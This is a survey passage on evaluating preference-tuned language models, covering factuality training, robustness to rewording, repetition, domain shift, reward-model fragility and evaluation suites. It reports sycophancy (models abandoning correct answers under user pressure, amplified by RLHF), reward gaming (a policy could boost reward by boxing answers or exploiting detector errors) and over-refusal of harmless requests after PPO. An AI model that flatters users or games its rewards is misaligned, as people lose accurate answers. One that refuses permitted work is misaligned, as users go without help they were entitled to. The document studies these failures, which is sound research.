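Longer answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each claim is true with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. A short-answer test largely avoids this effect. Anyone reporting a hallucination rate per answer should therefore also report the average answer length.

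### Correcting the preference data

F-DPO builds the correction into training. GPT-4o-mini labels every answer in the preference data as factual or hallucinated, this time under an extremely strict prompt that has it count vague or unverifiable answers as hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. A language model also inserted two or three plausible errors into correct answers to create more rejected answers. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had one factual and one hallucinated answer, 15,000 had two factual answers, and 10,000 had two hallucinated ones.

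The second change is a margin in the loss. With $u$ as before for $\beta$ times the log of $\rho_\theta(y_w)/\rho_\theta(y_l)$, the loss on one pair becomes:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if the two have the same label, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the margin. The team used $\lambda = 100$, so the margin is 10 if $\beta$ is 0.1. Once training has widened the gap to $u = 2$, the pair's gradient weight is 12% of its maximum under standard DPO and more than 99% under F-DPO.

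On Qwen3-8B, the full method cut the hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084, compared with 0.302 for standard DPO. Swapping labels alone lowered the rate to 0.280 and adding the margin alone lowered it to 0.150, so the margin accounted for most of the improvement over standard DPO. Gemma 2 9B did slightly better with only the swapped labels than with the full method. Gemma 2 2B ended at 0.116, which was better than after standard DPO but still above its starting rate of 0.098.

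GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o-mini's biases. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version avoids this problem because it is scored against an answer key. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on it rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with standard DPO. This is good evidence that F-DPO's improvement to that model was real, although choosing a true statement from a list is easier than writing one.

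The effect on helpfulness depends on the test set. On the held-out Skywork prompts, GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness ratings rose for all seven models. Qwen3-8B, which had the largest factual gain on these prompts, went from 4.76 to 7.07 out of 10. On AlpacaEval, six models kept or slightly improved their ratings, but Qwen3-8B fell from 8.21 to 8.00. Its share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%, and its hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this as a local trade-off between helpfulness and factuality, but Qwen3-8B got slightly worse on both.

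A wide margin could also affect calibration, which the team did not measure. The bounded-margin DPO from the previous section caps the gap between the two answers to limit overconfidence, whereas F-DPO widens it for 20,000 pairs. A developer who uses F-DPO should count high-confidence errors before and after training.

### Factuality tuning outside its training subject

Gains from factuality training may not extend beyond the kind of text used for it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested this by training Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B only on biographies of famous people. Each model wrote several biographies per person, and in each pair the one with the higher share of supported claims, as measured by FActScore, became the preferred answer. This gave about 2,700 pairs per model. They then applied DPO and four other preference methods. The table shows the results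 for DPO, in per cent.

| Test | Llama 2 7B: before → after | Llama 3 8B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 → 87.4 | 86.4 → 91.9 |
| Other long answers | 60.4 → 62.4 | 69.1 → 72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0 → 36.2 | 82.9 → 56.0 |
| Short factual questions | 68.1 → 65.1 | 74.3 → 70.2 |

In Llama 3's biographies, the average number of true claims rose from 33.9 to 35.8 while false ones fell from 5.4 to 3.2, so the improvement did not come from saying less. But the model's score for noticing that a question rested on a false assumption fell by 27 points, a loss that evaluating only biographies would not have revealed.

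Llama 2, by contrast, improved on the same questions under all five methods, although it started from a very low score. Scores on short questions fell more consistently, dropping in all ten combinations of model and method, but some of the drops were under a point. More biography pairs also made this decline worse in Llama 2.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to "under-alignment", meaning that training barely changed the model's behaviour on unfamiliar requests. They compared the tuned Llama 2's word choices with the original model's preferences and found less than a third as many changes on other long answers as on biographies. Under-alignment could explain why those answers improved so little, but it can't explain Llama 3's 27-point drop on false premises, because a model that had barely changed would not have dropped that far.

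To address this, they added preferences about single facts. They split the biographies into atomic claims and asked the model several times whether each one was true. When it was right only some of the time, they used the correct response as the preferred one. Adding about 2,000 such pairs to Llama 3's DPO training raised its score on short questions from 70.2 to 77.3 and its score on false premises from 56.0 to 67.3. Its score on biographies fell from 91.9 to 90.7, and its score on other long answers fell from 72.3 to 69.5, about where it had started.

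Training on preferences built from ordinary trivia questions about the same famous people did just as well on short questions, at 77.9, but left the score on questions with false premises at 50.2. Much of the gain on short questions may therefore come from practice with short questions rather than from the specific facts. A factuality evaluation should include at least one short-form test, one long-form test and some questions with false premises, and at least one of these should cover subjects absent from the training data.

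### Confidence in each claim

Liu and Wang's method, CURE, trains a model to attach a confidence to every claim in a long answer. The model first reasons about the question, then lists its claims and gives each a number from 0 to 1, such as 0.3 for a date it is unsure of. To train the model to give better confidences, the team corrected those in its own outputs and used DPO to make it prefer the corrected versions. Both versions contained the same claims, so the preference did not depend on the claims' accuracy.

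Reinforcement learning then improves the claims. If $z_k$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, an answer that meets the format and relevance rules earns:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{n}(z_k - \epsilon)$$

The main experiments set $\epsilon$ at 0.6, so a true claim adds 0.4 to the score and a false one subtracts 0.6. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This is the same incentive as Kalai and colleagues' penalty with a threshold of 0.6, applied to each claim instead of each question. In the earlier example, the answer with 17 true claims out of 20 would score 5 and the answer with 32 out of 40 would score 8. With $\epsilon$ at 0.8, the shorter answer would score higher, with 1 point against 0.

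On FactBench, CURE raised the precision of Llama 3.1 8B to 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for an earlier reinforcement-learning method that did not model confidence. On Biography, it reached 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for the earlier method and 45.7% for the starting model. The exact size of CURE's lead is uncertain. Liu and Wang took the earlier method's scores from that method's paper. CURE lists its own claims, whereas VeriScore extracted them from the other models' answers. VeriScore also supplied both the correctness labels for training and the final scores. However, the gap on Biography is probably too large to be explained by differences in how answers were split into claims.

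The effect on calibration was mixed. AUROC on FactBench rose from 0.54 to 0.67, so the model's confidence better separated true claims from false ones. On Biography, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68, and ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189. When the team trained accuracy and confidence together with one reward, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9.

Users can also set a minimum confidence, and the model then omits claims below it. Raising the minimum increases precision and lowers recall without retraining. Comparing two checkpoints at a single setting could therefore mislead, and plotting precision against recall over several settings would be fairer.

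### Learning from wrong answers

For some questions, a developer has no correct answer to use as the preferred one. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth. For example, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, 8 is less wrong than 11. For biographies, the less wrong answer was the one with the higher FActScore.

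The team mostly relied on GPT-4o to choose the less wrong answer, since the method is meant for cases without an answer key. When GPT-4o graded each answer, it chose correctly 71% of the time among the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps in grade. The team then ran DPO on 4,000 pairs for each of four tasks and tried several ways of choosing the pairs. On average, accuracy rose by 4.5 points and ECE fell by 4.4 points, even though no training pair contained a correct answer.

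In biographies that still contained errors, the share of supported claims rose from 53% to between 62% and 70%, depending on how the team chose the pairs. FActScore measures only precision, so shorter or more cautious biographies could explain part of the increase. The test sets were also small, with roughly 60 questions or fewer per task. Calibration on one multiple-choice task got worse in half of the set-ups.

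Correct answers are more useful when they are available. Training on pairs of a right and a wrong answer raised accuracy by up to 13 points on average across the three tasks other than biographies. Mixing these with pairs of wrong answers gave the best calibration, reducing ECE by up to 10.7 points on average. Yao and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference data harm calibration partly because the data never show a model that some errors are worse than others. The result from mixed training is consistent with that idea, but mixing also changed how many right answers the model saw, so the result doesn't isolate the cause.

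## Measuring robustness to rewording, new subject matter and user pressure

Most factuality tests include each question once, in one wording, and score only the first answer, so they can't measure robustness. A model may handle rewording well but new subject matter or user objections badly, and its answer may change when the same question is repeated word for word. Each case needs its own procedure and score.

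| What changes | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | Ask each question in several equivalent wordings | Worst-case score, and the gap between best and worst |
| Subject matter | Test on prompts like the training data and on prompts unlike it | Score inside the training domain minus score outside it |
| Pressure from the user | Object to the answer without giving a reason | Share of right answers that the model abandons |
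| Nothing | Ask the same question several times | Share of questions that the model gets right every time |

### Rewording and format

Suppose an evaluator writes each of ten questions in the same five styles, such as a bare question, a polite request and a fill-in-the-blank sentence. The model gives these answers.

| Question | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 | Style 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
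| 1 to 5 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 9 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model gets 40 of the 50 answers right, so its average accuracy is 80%. But it gets only five of the ten questions right in every style. Let $z_{iw}$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ in style $w$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the number of questions. The worst-case and best-case scores are:

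$$\text{worst} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{w} z_{iw}, \qquad \text{best} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\max_{w} z_{iw}$$

Here the worst case is 50% and the best case is 100%, a gap of 50 points. Comparing only the totals for each style would miss this gap, because every style scores 80%. A second model that got eight questions right in all five styles and two wrong in all five would also average 80%, but its worst case would be 80% too. The second model lacks two facts, while the first can produce all ten but is unreliable on half of them.

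Real models resemble the first model more than a comparison of styles would suggest. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that the interaction between wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and that a single wording was rarely the best or worst for all of them. Sadrieh therefore argues for measuring variation question by question.

The same thesis also cites earlier work in which purely cosmetic differences between prompt formats, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

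In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) applied the question-by-question approach to win rates. They took 100 AlpacaEval requests, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the opponent.

| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.6 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
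| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

The largest model's win rate differed by 45 points between the least and most favourable wordings of each request. Llama 2 7B was slightly ahead of Mistral on the original wordings but behind it on average across all the wordings.

Some of the 45-point gap between the best and worst of the eleven results would appear even if wording had no effect, because the answers or the judge's verdicts can vary from run to run. This chance gap grows with the number of wordings. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly each time, independently of the wording, it gets a question right in all of five wordings 59% of the time and in all of ten only 35% of the time. Both checkpoints should therefore be tested with the same number of wordings. The evaluator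 should also repeat a single wording that many times and measure the gap between its best and worst results. Only the amount by which the gap across wordings exceeds this one is an effect of wording.

The SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned one both need to be tested on every paraphrase, rather than on a short list of known bad wordings, because a wording that the SFT checkpoint handles badly may work well for the preference-tuned one. Cao and colleagues found that the worst paraphrase of a request was almost never the same for all seven models, and agreement was only moderate even among the three Llama models.

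The way questions are selected can also exaggerate a gain in robustness. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) collected multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered reliably in some wordings but not in others, then trained three models to check their answers against a paraphrase. On general-knowledge questions, the average standard deviation of Llama's accuracy across wordings fell from 0.22 to 0.16. But the questions had been selected because Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would probably have made it look more consistent. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, improved less. Selecting questions that the SFT checkpoint answers inconsistently will exaggerate the tuned checkpoint's improvement in the same way.

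Consistency can also improve while accuracy gets worse. On Choi's mathematics questions, Llama became more consistent, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. The worst-case score is more useful than the spread alone because it also counts errors the model makes consistently.

### Which training stage makes models sensitive to wording

SFT can make models more sensitive to rewording. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained five base models on three sets of example answers and measured their sensitivity to spelling errors, rewording and changes of format. The conventionally trained models were often more sensitive than their base models. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive after training on each of the three sets.

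The loss function seems to be part of the reason. Conventional SFT computes the loss only on the words of the answer. When Chatterjee and colleagues gave these words less weight, sensitivity consistently fell. They suggest that full weight encourages a model to memorise patterns in the answers.

Training on several wordings of each task helps, but not enough. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared ways of doing this on four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 11 data sets from types of task not used in training. Scores measured overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 1. In the simplest effective method, each training batch used only one wording, though the wording varied between batches. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score on the worst wording was 0.210 after training on a single wording and 0.363 with this method. For Llama 3.1 8B,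 however, several of the methods lowered the score on the worst wording.

Under every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance. This gap is between each template's average performance over many examples, so it leaves out the kind of variation that cancels out in the ten-question example.

Two more elaborate methods, which add a penalty for treating equivalent prompts differently, mostly did no better than the simple one. Each reduced the difference it penalised during training, but the improvement largely disappeared on new tasks. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, instead trained models while disturbing their internal representation of the prompt to imitate an awkward paraphrase. On the requests from Cao and colleagues, this raised worst-case win rates by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary SFT, which is small compared with a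 gap of 45 points.

None of these results shows whether DPO or RLHF makes a model more or less sensitive to rewording. Cao and colleagues tested only finished assistants, and Sadrieh and Štefánik stopped at SFT. Chatterjee and colleagues applied DPO to all their models, but compared their sensitivity to wording only before that step. The effect of DPO would be easy to test, since the Tülu 3 checkpoints are public and anyone can give the same paraphrases to the SFT and DPO versions.

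### Repetition

A model that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose a model answers a prompt six times and gets five right. Its single-try accuracy is 83%, but a user who needs four right answers in a row has a much lower chance of getting them. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the estimated probability that $k$ answers are all right is:

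$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no mistake. With $n = 6$, $c = 5$ and $k = 4$, it is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but that method overestimates the true figure on average.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The prompts form 136 families of four, in which the names, clause order or layout change but the task stays the same. The strictest score multiplies $\text{pass}^4$ across a family, so all 16 answers have to be right.

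| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. If their mistakes had fallen at random, the strictest score would have been only about 60%, so the mistakes cluster, and they do so much more on individual prompts than on whole families. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely than usual to fail others in the same family, and most families with any mistakes had them on just one prompt. On average across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times and half from prompts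 it got right only sometimes.

These figures probably understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed. Errors of visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%.

In the study, more reasoning before the answer raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's strictest score from 35.3% to 67.6%, so an evaluator comparing two checkpoints should give both the same reasoning settings. The study also counts refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6% of runs, but this lowered its strictest score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A checkpoint that refuses more after preference tuning can look unreliable for that reason alone, so the evaluator should report refusals separately.

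Kelly and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so their results can't show what preference tuning did. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect evidence. They had an SFT model and the RLHF model trained from it each write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though a test for logical contradictions between them found no meaningful difference. A stronger KL penalty, which should keep the RLHF model closer to the more varied SFT model, reduced diversity further.

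Less variety should make repeated answers agree more often, whether they are right or wrong. In the earlier example of sharpening, a reward that favours answer A raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.92. If A is right, the chance of four right answers in a row rises from 13% to 72%. If the reward instead favours B by the same amount, the probability of A falls to 0.17 and the chance of four right answers falls below 0.1%. Preference tuning might therefore move questions out of the "sometimes right" group, so that the model gets some of them right every time and others never. This is a prediction, since Kirk and colleagues measured the variety of summaries, not the correctness of repeated answers. An evaluator can test it by counting the questions that each checkpoint gets right every time, sometimes and never.

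### New subject matter

The usual measure here is the generalisation gap, the score on prompts like the training data minus the score on prompts unlike it. The evaluator gives both checkpoints two sets of new prompts, one from the same sources as the preference data and one from elsewhere.

The gap between scores inside and outside the training domain can mislead on its own. Suppose the SFT checkpoint scores 60% inside the domain and 45% outside it, and the tuned checkpoint scores 70% and 50%. The gap grows from 15 points to 20, even though the tuned checkpoint is better in both places. A third checkpoint that scored 50% and 45% would have the smallest gap, but it would be worse than the SFT checkpoint inside the domain and no better outside it. The report should therefore include the SFT and tuned checkpoints' scores both inside and outside the domain.

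Kirk and colleagues made this comparison for RLHF with models based on LLaMA 7B. They trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. They trained a second set of models on machine-written instructions and tested them on AlpacaEval's requests and on a harder set in which each request contained several steps. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every set, familiar or not. The gaps were about the same for both methods on news articles and AlpacaEval, and clearly smaller for RLHF only on the multi-step instructions. In direct comparisons, RLHF's lead over SFT was about 3.5 points larger on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, a difference that the gaps did not show.

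The study also tried best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. In summarisation, the gap was the same as for SFT alone. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% on Reddit posts to 71.6% on news. People also agree less about news summaries, so the reward model may have transferred almost perfectly. If so, the drop in quality came from the SFT model, which generated the candidate summaries.

All of this concerns win rates, but factual accuracy can fall outside the training domain while rising inside it, as it did for Llama 3 in the biography training by Yuan and colleagues. An evaluator should therefore measure the gap between domains in accuracy as well as win rate. Some of the domain-shift comparisons of PPO, DPO and related methods in the next section do this.

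### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In the usual test, the model answers a question, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The objection contains no new information, so a model that has correctly given the length of the Hundred Years' War as 116 years has no reason to change its answer. The main score is the share of correct first answers that the model abandons.

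Evaluators need to report that share together with the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects. A model that never backs down keeps its wrong answers along with its right ones, while one that always backs down loses every right answer. Suppose an evaluator asks two checkpoints 100 questions.

| | SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 60 | 70 |
| Right answers abandoned | 12 (20%) | 21 (30%) |
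| Wrong answers corrected | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Right after the objection | 58 | 59 |

The tuned checkpoint starts 10 points ahead and finishes 1 point ahead. Some of the right answers it changes may be ones it learned recently and weakly. Comparing the two checkpoints only on questions that both got right at first removes this difference. A control in which the user neutrally asks for the answer again is also useful, because some answers would change anyway. The test should also include correct objections that give a reason, so that a model that never changes its answer doesn't get a perfect score.

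In a second version of the test, the user suggests a wrong answer in the question, with words such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". The score is how much accuracy falls compared with the neutral question.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide both a before-and-after comparison and an explanation. On questions with these two kinds of pressure, a PPO-tuned model was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart. The explanation follows from the solution to the RLHF objective. For a prompt that contains a false claim, tuning changes the odds of agreeing with the user as follows:

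$$\frac{P^*(\text{agree})}{P^*(\text{disagree})} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{disagree})}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{disagree}}}$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under the SFT model and $P^*$ is the probability under the optimal tuned model. $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the SFT model's agreeing answers, where $r$ is the reward, and $m_{\text{disagree}}$ is the same average over its disagreeing answers. If the SFT model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every disagreeing one, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of 2.7 and the tuned model agrees 40% of the time. If the SFT model is sure of a fact and agrees only 1% of the time, the tuned model agrees less than 3% of the time.

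Whether training makes the model agree more or less can depend on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while one in ten disagreeing answers is excellent and earns 5, and the rest earn 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. With $\beta$ at 10, which permits only a small change, $m_{\text{agree}}$ is 1.11 and $m_{\text{disagree}}$ is 1.06, so the model agrees slightly more. With $\beta$ at 1, they are 2.7 and 15.7, and the model learns to give the excellent disagreeing answers. Testing only the final checkpoint could miss this reversal.

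Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 disagreeing answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

On most prompts these reward models favoured correcting the user, but the PPO model was still more sycophantic overall. The net effect depends on how large the reward differences are and how undecided the SFT model was, as well as on the number of prompts. A reward model can therefore prefer the truth most of the time and still train a model to give in more often. The experiments used PPO and best-of-N, so they don't show how much DPO contributes to sycophancy.

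Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts $\beta\log(m_{\text{agree}}/m_{\text{disagree}})$ from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that number is positive. In the first example above, the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage. They have not tested the correction in a full training run, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. A developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' claims are false, and a model in training might learn to exploit mistakes in the detection or in the judgments of falsity. Sycophancy also occurs in deployed models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users (discussed in a later section).

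### Reward models that react to wording

The reward model can also be fragile. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs of answers from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are deliberately confusing, such as adding the comment "bad" after each line of correct code and "good" after each line of faulty code.

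In the mathematics questions, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. It had apparently learned to reward the box as well as the mathematics, so a language model trained against it could raise its reward by boxing its answers, whether or not they were correct.

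To address this, the team trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of a standard reward model.

| RewardBench category | Standard: original → altered | Trained on paraphrases: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
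| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the altered ones shrank in every category, even for kinds of change that the training had not included. In three categories, accuracy on the altered pairs also rose. On safety it fell from 75.3% to 73.1%, and the drop shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs fell even more. The new reward model was therefore more robust on safety as measured by the size of the drop, but less accurate on both versions.

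The extra training reduced accuracy on the original pairs in all four categories, so a developer using only RewardBench would have chosen the standard model. But when the team used each reward model for alignment, the paraphrase-trained one produced the preferred output in up to 59% of comparisons. Those comparisons again measure preference, not whether the resulting language model answers a reworded question more consistently. A reward model with stable scores could also still favour agreement with a mistaken user.

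## Evaluation suites and studies that report several qualities together

An evaluator can build a separate test for each quality or start from a suite, a collection of tests that share software and settings. A suite saves work and makes results easier to compare with other people's, but the best-known suites have gaps, most often in calibration.

### Choosing a suite

| Suite | Qualities | Source of scores | Calibration | Robustness |
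|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, original version | Accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity, efficiency | Mostly known answers | Yes | Yes |
| HELM Lite | Accuracy on nine data sets | Known answers | No | No |
| SOS-Bench | World knowledge, instruction-following, safety | Known answers | No | No |
| DecodingTrust | Toxicity, stereotypes, fairness, privacy, machine ethics, robustness | Known answers and automatic classifiers | No | Yes |
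| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, machine ethics, robustness | Known answers, classifiers and LLM judges | No | Yes |
| FLASK | Twelve skills, including factuality, completeness and conciseness | People or an LLM judge, skill by skill | No | No |

SOS-Bench suits an evaluator who wants to know whether tuning made the model lose knowledge, because it has enough questions to detect small losses. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM suit an evaluator worried about harms such as leaked personal data. FLASK can help explain a change in win rate because it separately grades skills that an overall verdict combines, but its factuality grade is still a judge's opinion.

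Only the original HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*) covers accuracy, calibration and robustness together. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) designed it to measure every quality on the same tasks, so that trade-offs would be visible. They tested 30 models on 16 core tasks with seven kinds of metric, and covered 98 of the 112 combinations of task and metric. For robustness, they made small changes to each question, such as typing errors, and counted the model's worst result.

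Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across the models, with some exceptions. For example, the 530-billion-parameter TNLG v2 scored 72.6% on questions about stories but 38.9% when the questions were altered. Calibration had no consistent relationship with accuracy. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a science test.

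A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a cheaper version of HELM, dropped calibration because many newer models did not expose their probabilities, and robustness because it correlated so well with accuracy. Neither reason applies to someone comparing two checkpoints. A developer has the probabilities of its own models, and anyone can prompt a closed model for its confidence.

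The correlation across very different models is also weak evidence about small changes within one model. Suppose 30 models range in accuracy from 30% to 80%, and their accuracy on altered questions is about 10 points lower, give or take 4. The correlation would be about 0.96, but a tuned checkpoint could still gain 2 points of accuracy and lose 4 points on altered questions without looking unusual.

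HELM Lite marks a correct answer as wrong if the format is wrong, which sometimes penalises chatty models. If preference tuning makes a model chattier, its score can fall without any loss of knowledge, so the evaluator should read a sample of the answers marked wrong. HELM Lite also ranks models by "mean win rate", which is the share of other models that a model outscores, averaged over the tasks. This figure doesn't measure anyone's preferences, and it depends on which models are compared.

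HELM, created by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers still fix significant bugs, but the leaderboards will get no new evaluations, and some tests may stop working as outside services change. The project's current description, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, still lists metrics beyond accuracy as a feature, with efficiency, bias and toxicity as examples. Anyone who wants to use HELM's calibration metrics should first confirm that they work with the models under test. For the other suites, the date of the last code change is a quick first check of whether they are still maintained.

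Many of the newer tests described in earlier sections focus on one quality. ConfidenceBench compares calibration, the FACTS Leaderboard covers factuality, and *Humanity's First Exam* measures reliability over repeated tries and small variations. Running one test of each kind covers more qualities than most suites do, but the tests use different questions, so their results can't be linked question by question.

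A developer can get that connection by applying HELM's original principle to a home-made test. Both checkpoints could answer 1,000 short factual questions, each in five wordings, and state their confidence in every answer. The evaluator can use the 5,000 answers from each checkpoint to measure accuracy, calibration error, high-confidence errors and worst-case accuracy across the wordings. Adding a turn in which the user objects to the answer makes it possible to measure sycophancy too. Because all these measurements use the same questions, the evaluator can also check whether confidence drops when the model answers a question inconsistently, which would give users some warning. Win rate needs a separate set of open-ended requests.

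### Five ways of using preferences, from one starting point

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared preference methods, rather than finished models, on a common set of tests. They trained LLaMA-7B on example answers, then tuned copies of that SFT checkpoint with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and doesn't need a frozen reference model. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, using PPO's reward model to choose the answer. The preference data combined general requests with examples about safety.

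Llama 3.1 70B compared each answer with a reference answer and judged it better, worse or equal on several qualities. The factuality and conciseness scores below are the percentages of answers judged better or equal. The middle columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered instead of refusing, so lower is better. All prompts came from outside the training domain, and the temperature was 1.0.

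| Method | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, multi-step requests | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.5 | 75.8 | 58.1 | 91.3 | 48.7 |
| Best of 16 | 62.6 | 82.9 | 45.3 | 73.9 | 33.5 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 75.4 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 85.0 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 25.6 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 85.8 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 31.9 |
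| ORPO | 62.1 | 81.1 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 44.1 |

DPO and KTO scored highest on factuality in both test sets. They differ by less than a point, which is far too little to rank them when each score has a 95% interval of about ±3 points. PPO scored 3.6 points above SFT on prompts like the training data (77.6 against 74.0), but no better than SFT on unfamiliar prompts. Kirk and colleagues, whose test sets the team reused, had found that PPO had a higher win rate than SFT on both kinds of prompt. The two PPO models had different training data, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results fit the team's suggestion that win rates also depend on qualities other than factuality.

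DPO and PPO were clearly the safest. Some of that improvement comes from the data, because the SFT model had no safety training. PPO's safety also came with more false refusals. It refused 5.2% of the harmless AlpacaEval requests, compared with 2.2% for DPO and 1.4% for SFT. Janiak and colleagues had limited PPO's divergence from the SFT model because false refusals rose steeply beyond that limit. PPO might have scored differently with another limit.

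DPO's answers tended to be long. In refusals the extra length could be useful, because the model often explained the danger or suggested a safe alternative. The team calls this proactivity. On BeaverTails, DPO scored 63% for proactivity, PPO 46% and SFT 10%. In answers to ordinary requests, the extra length was mostly a fault. PPO had the best balance of conciseness and proactivity. The combined measure of diversity, the fifth quality, differed little between methods.

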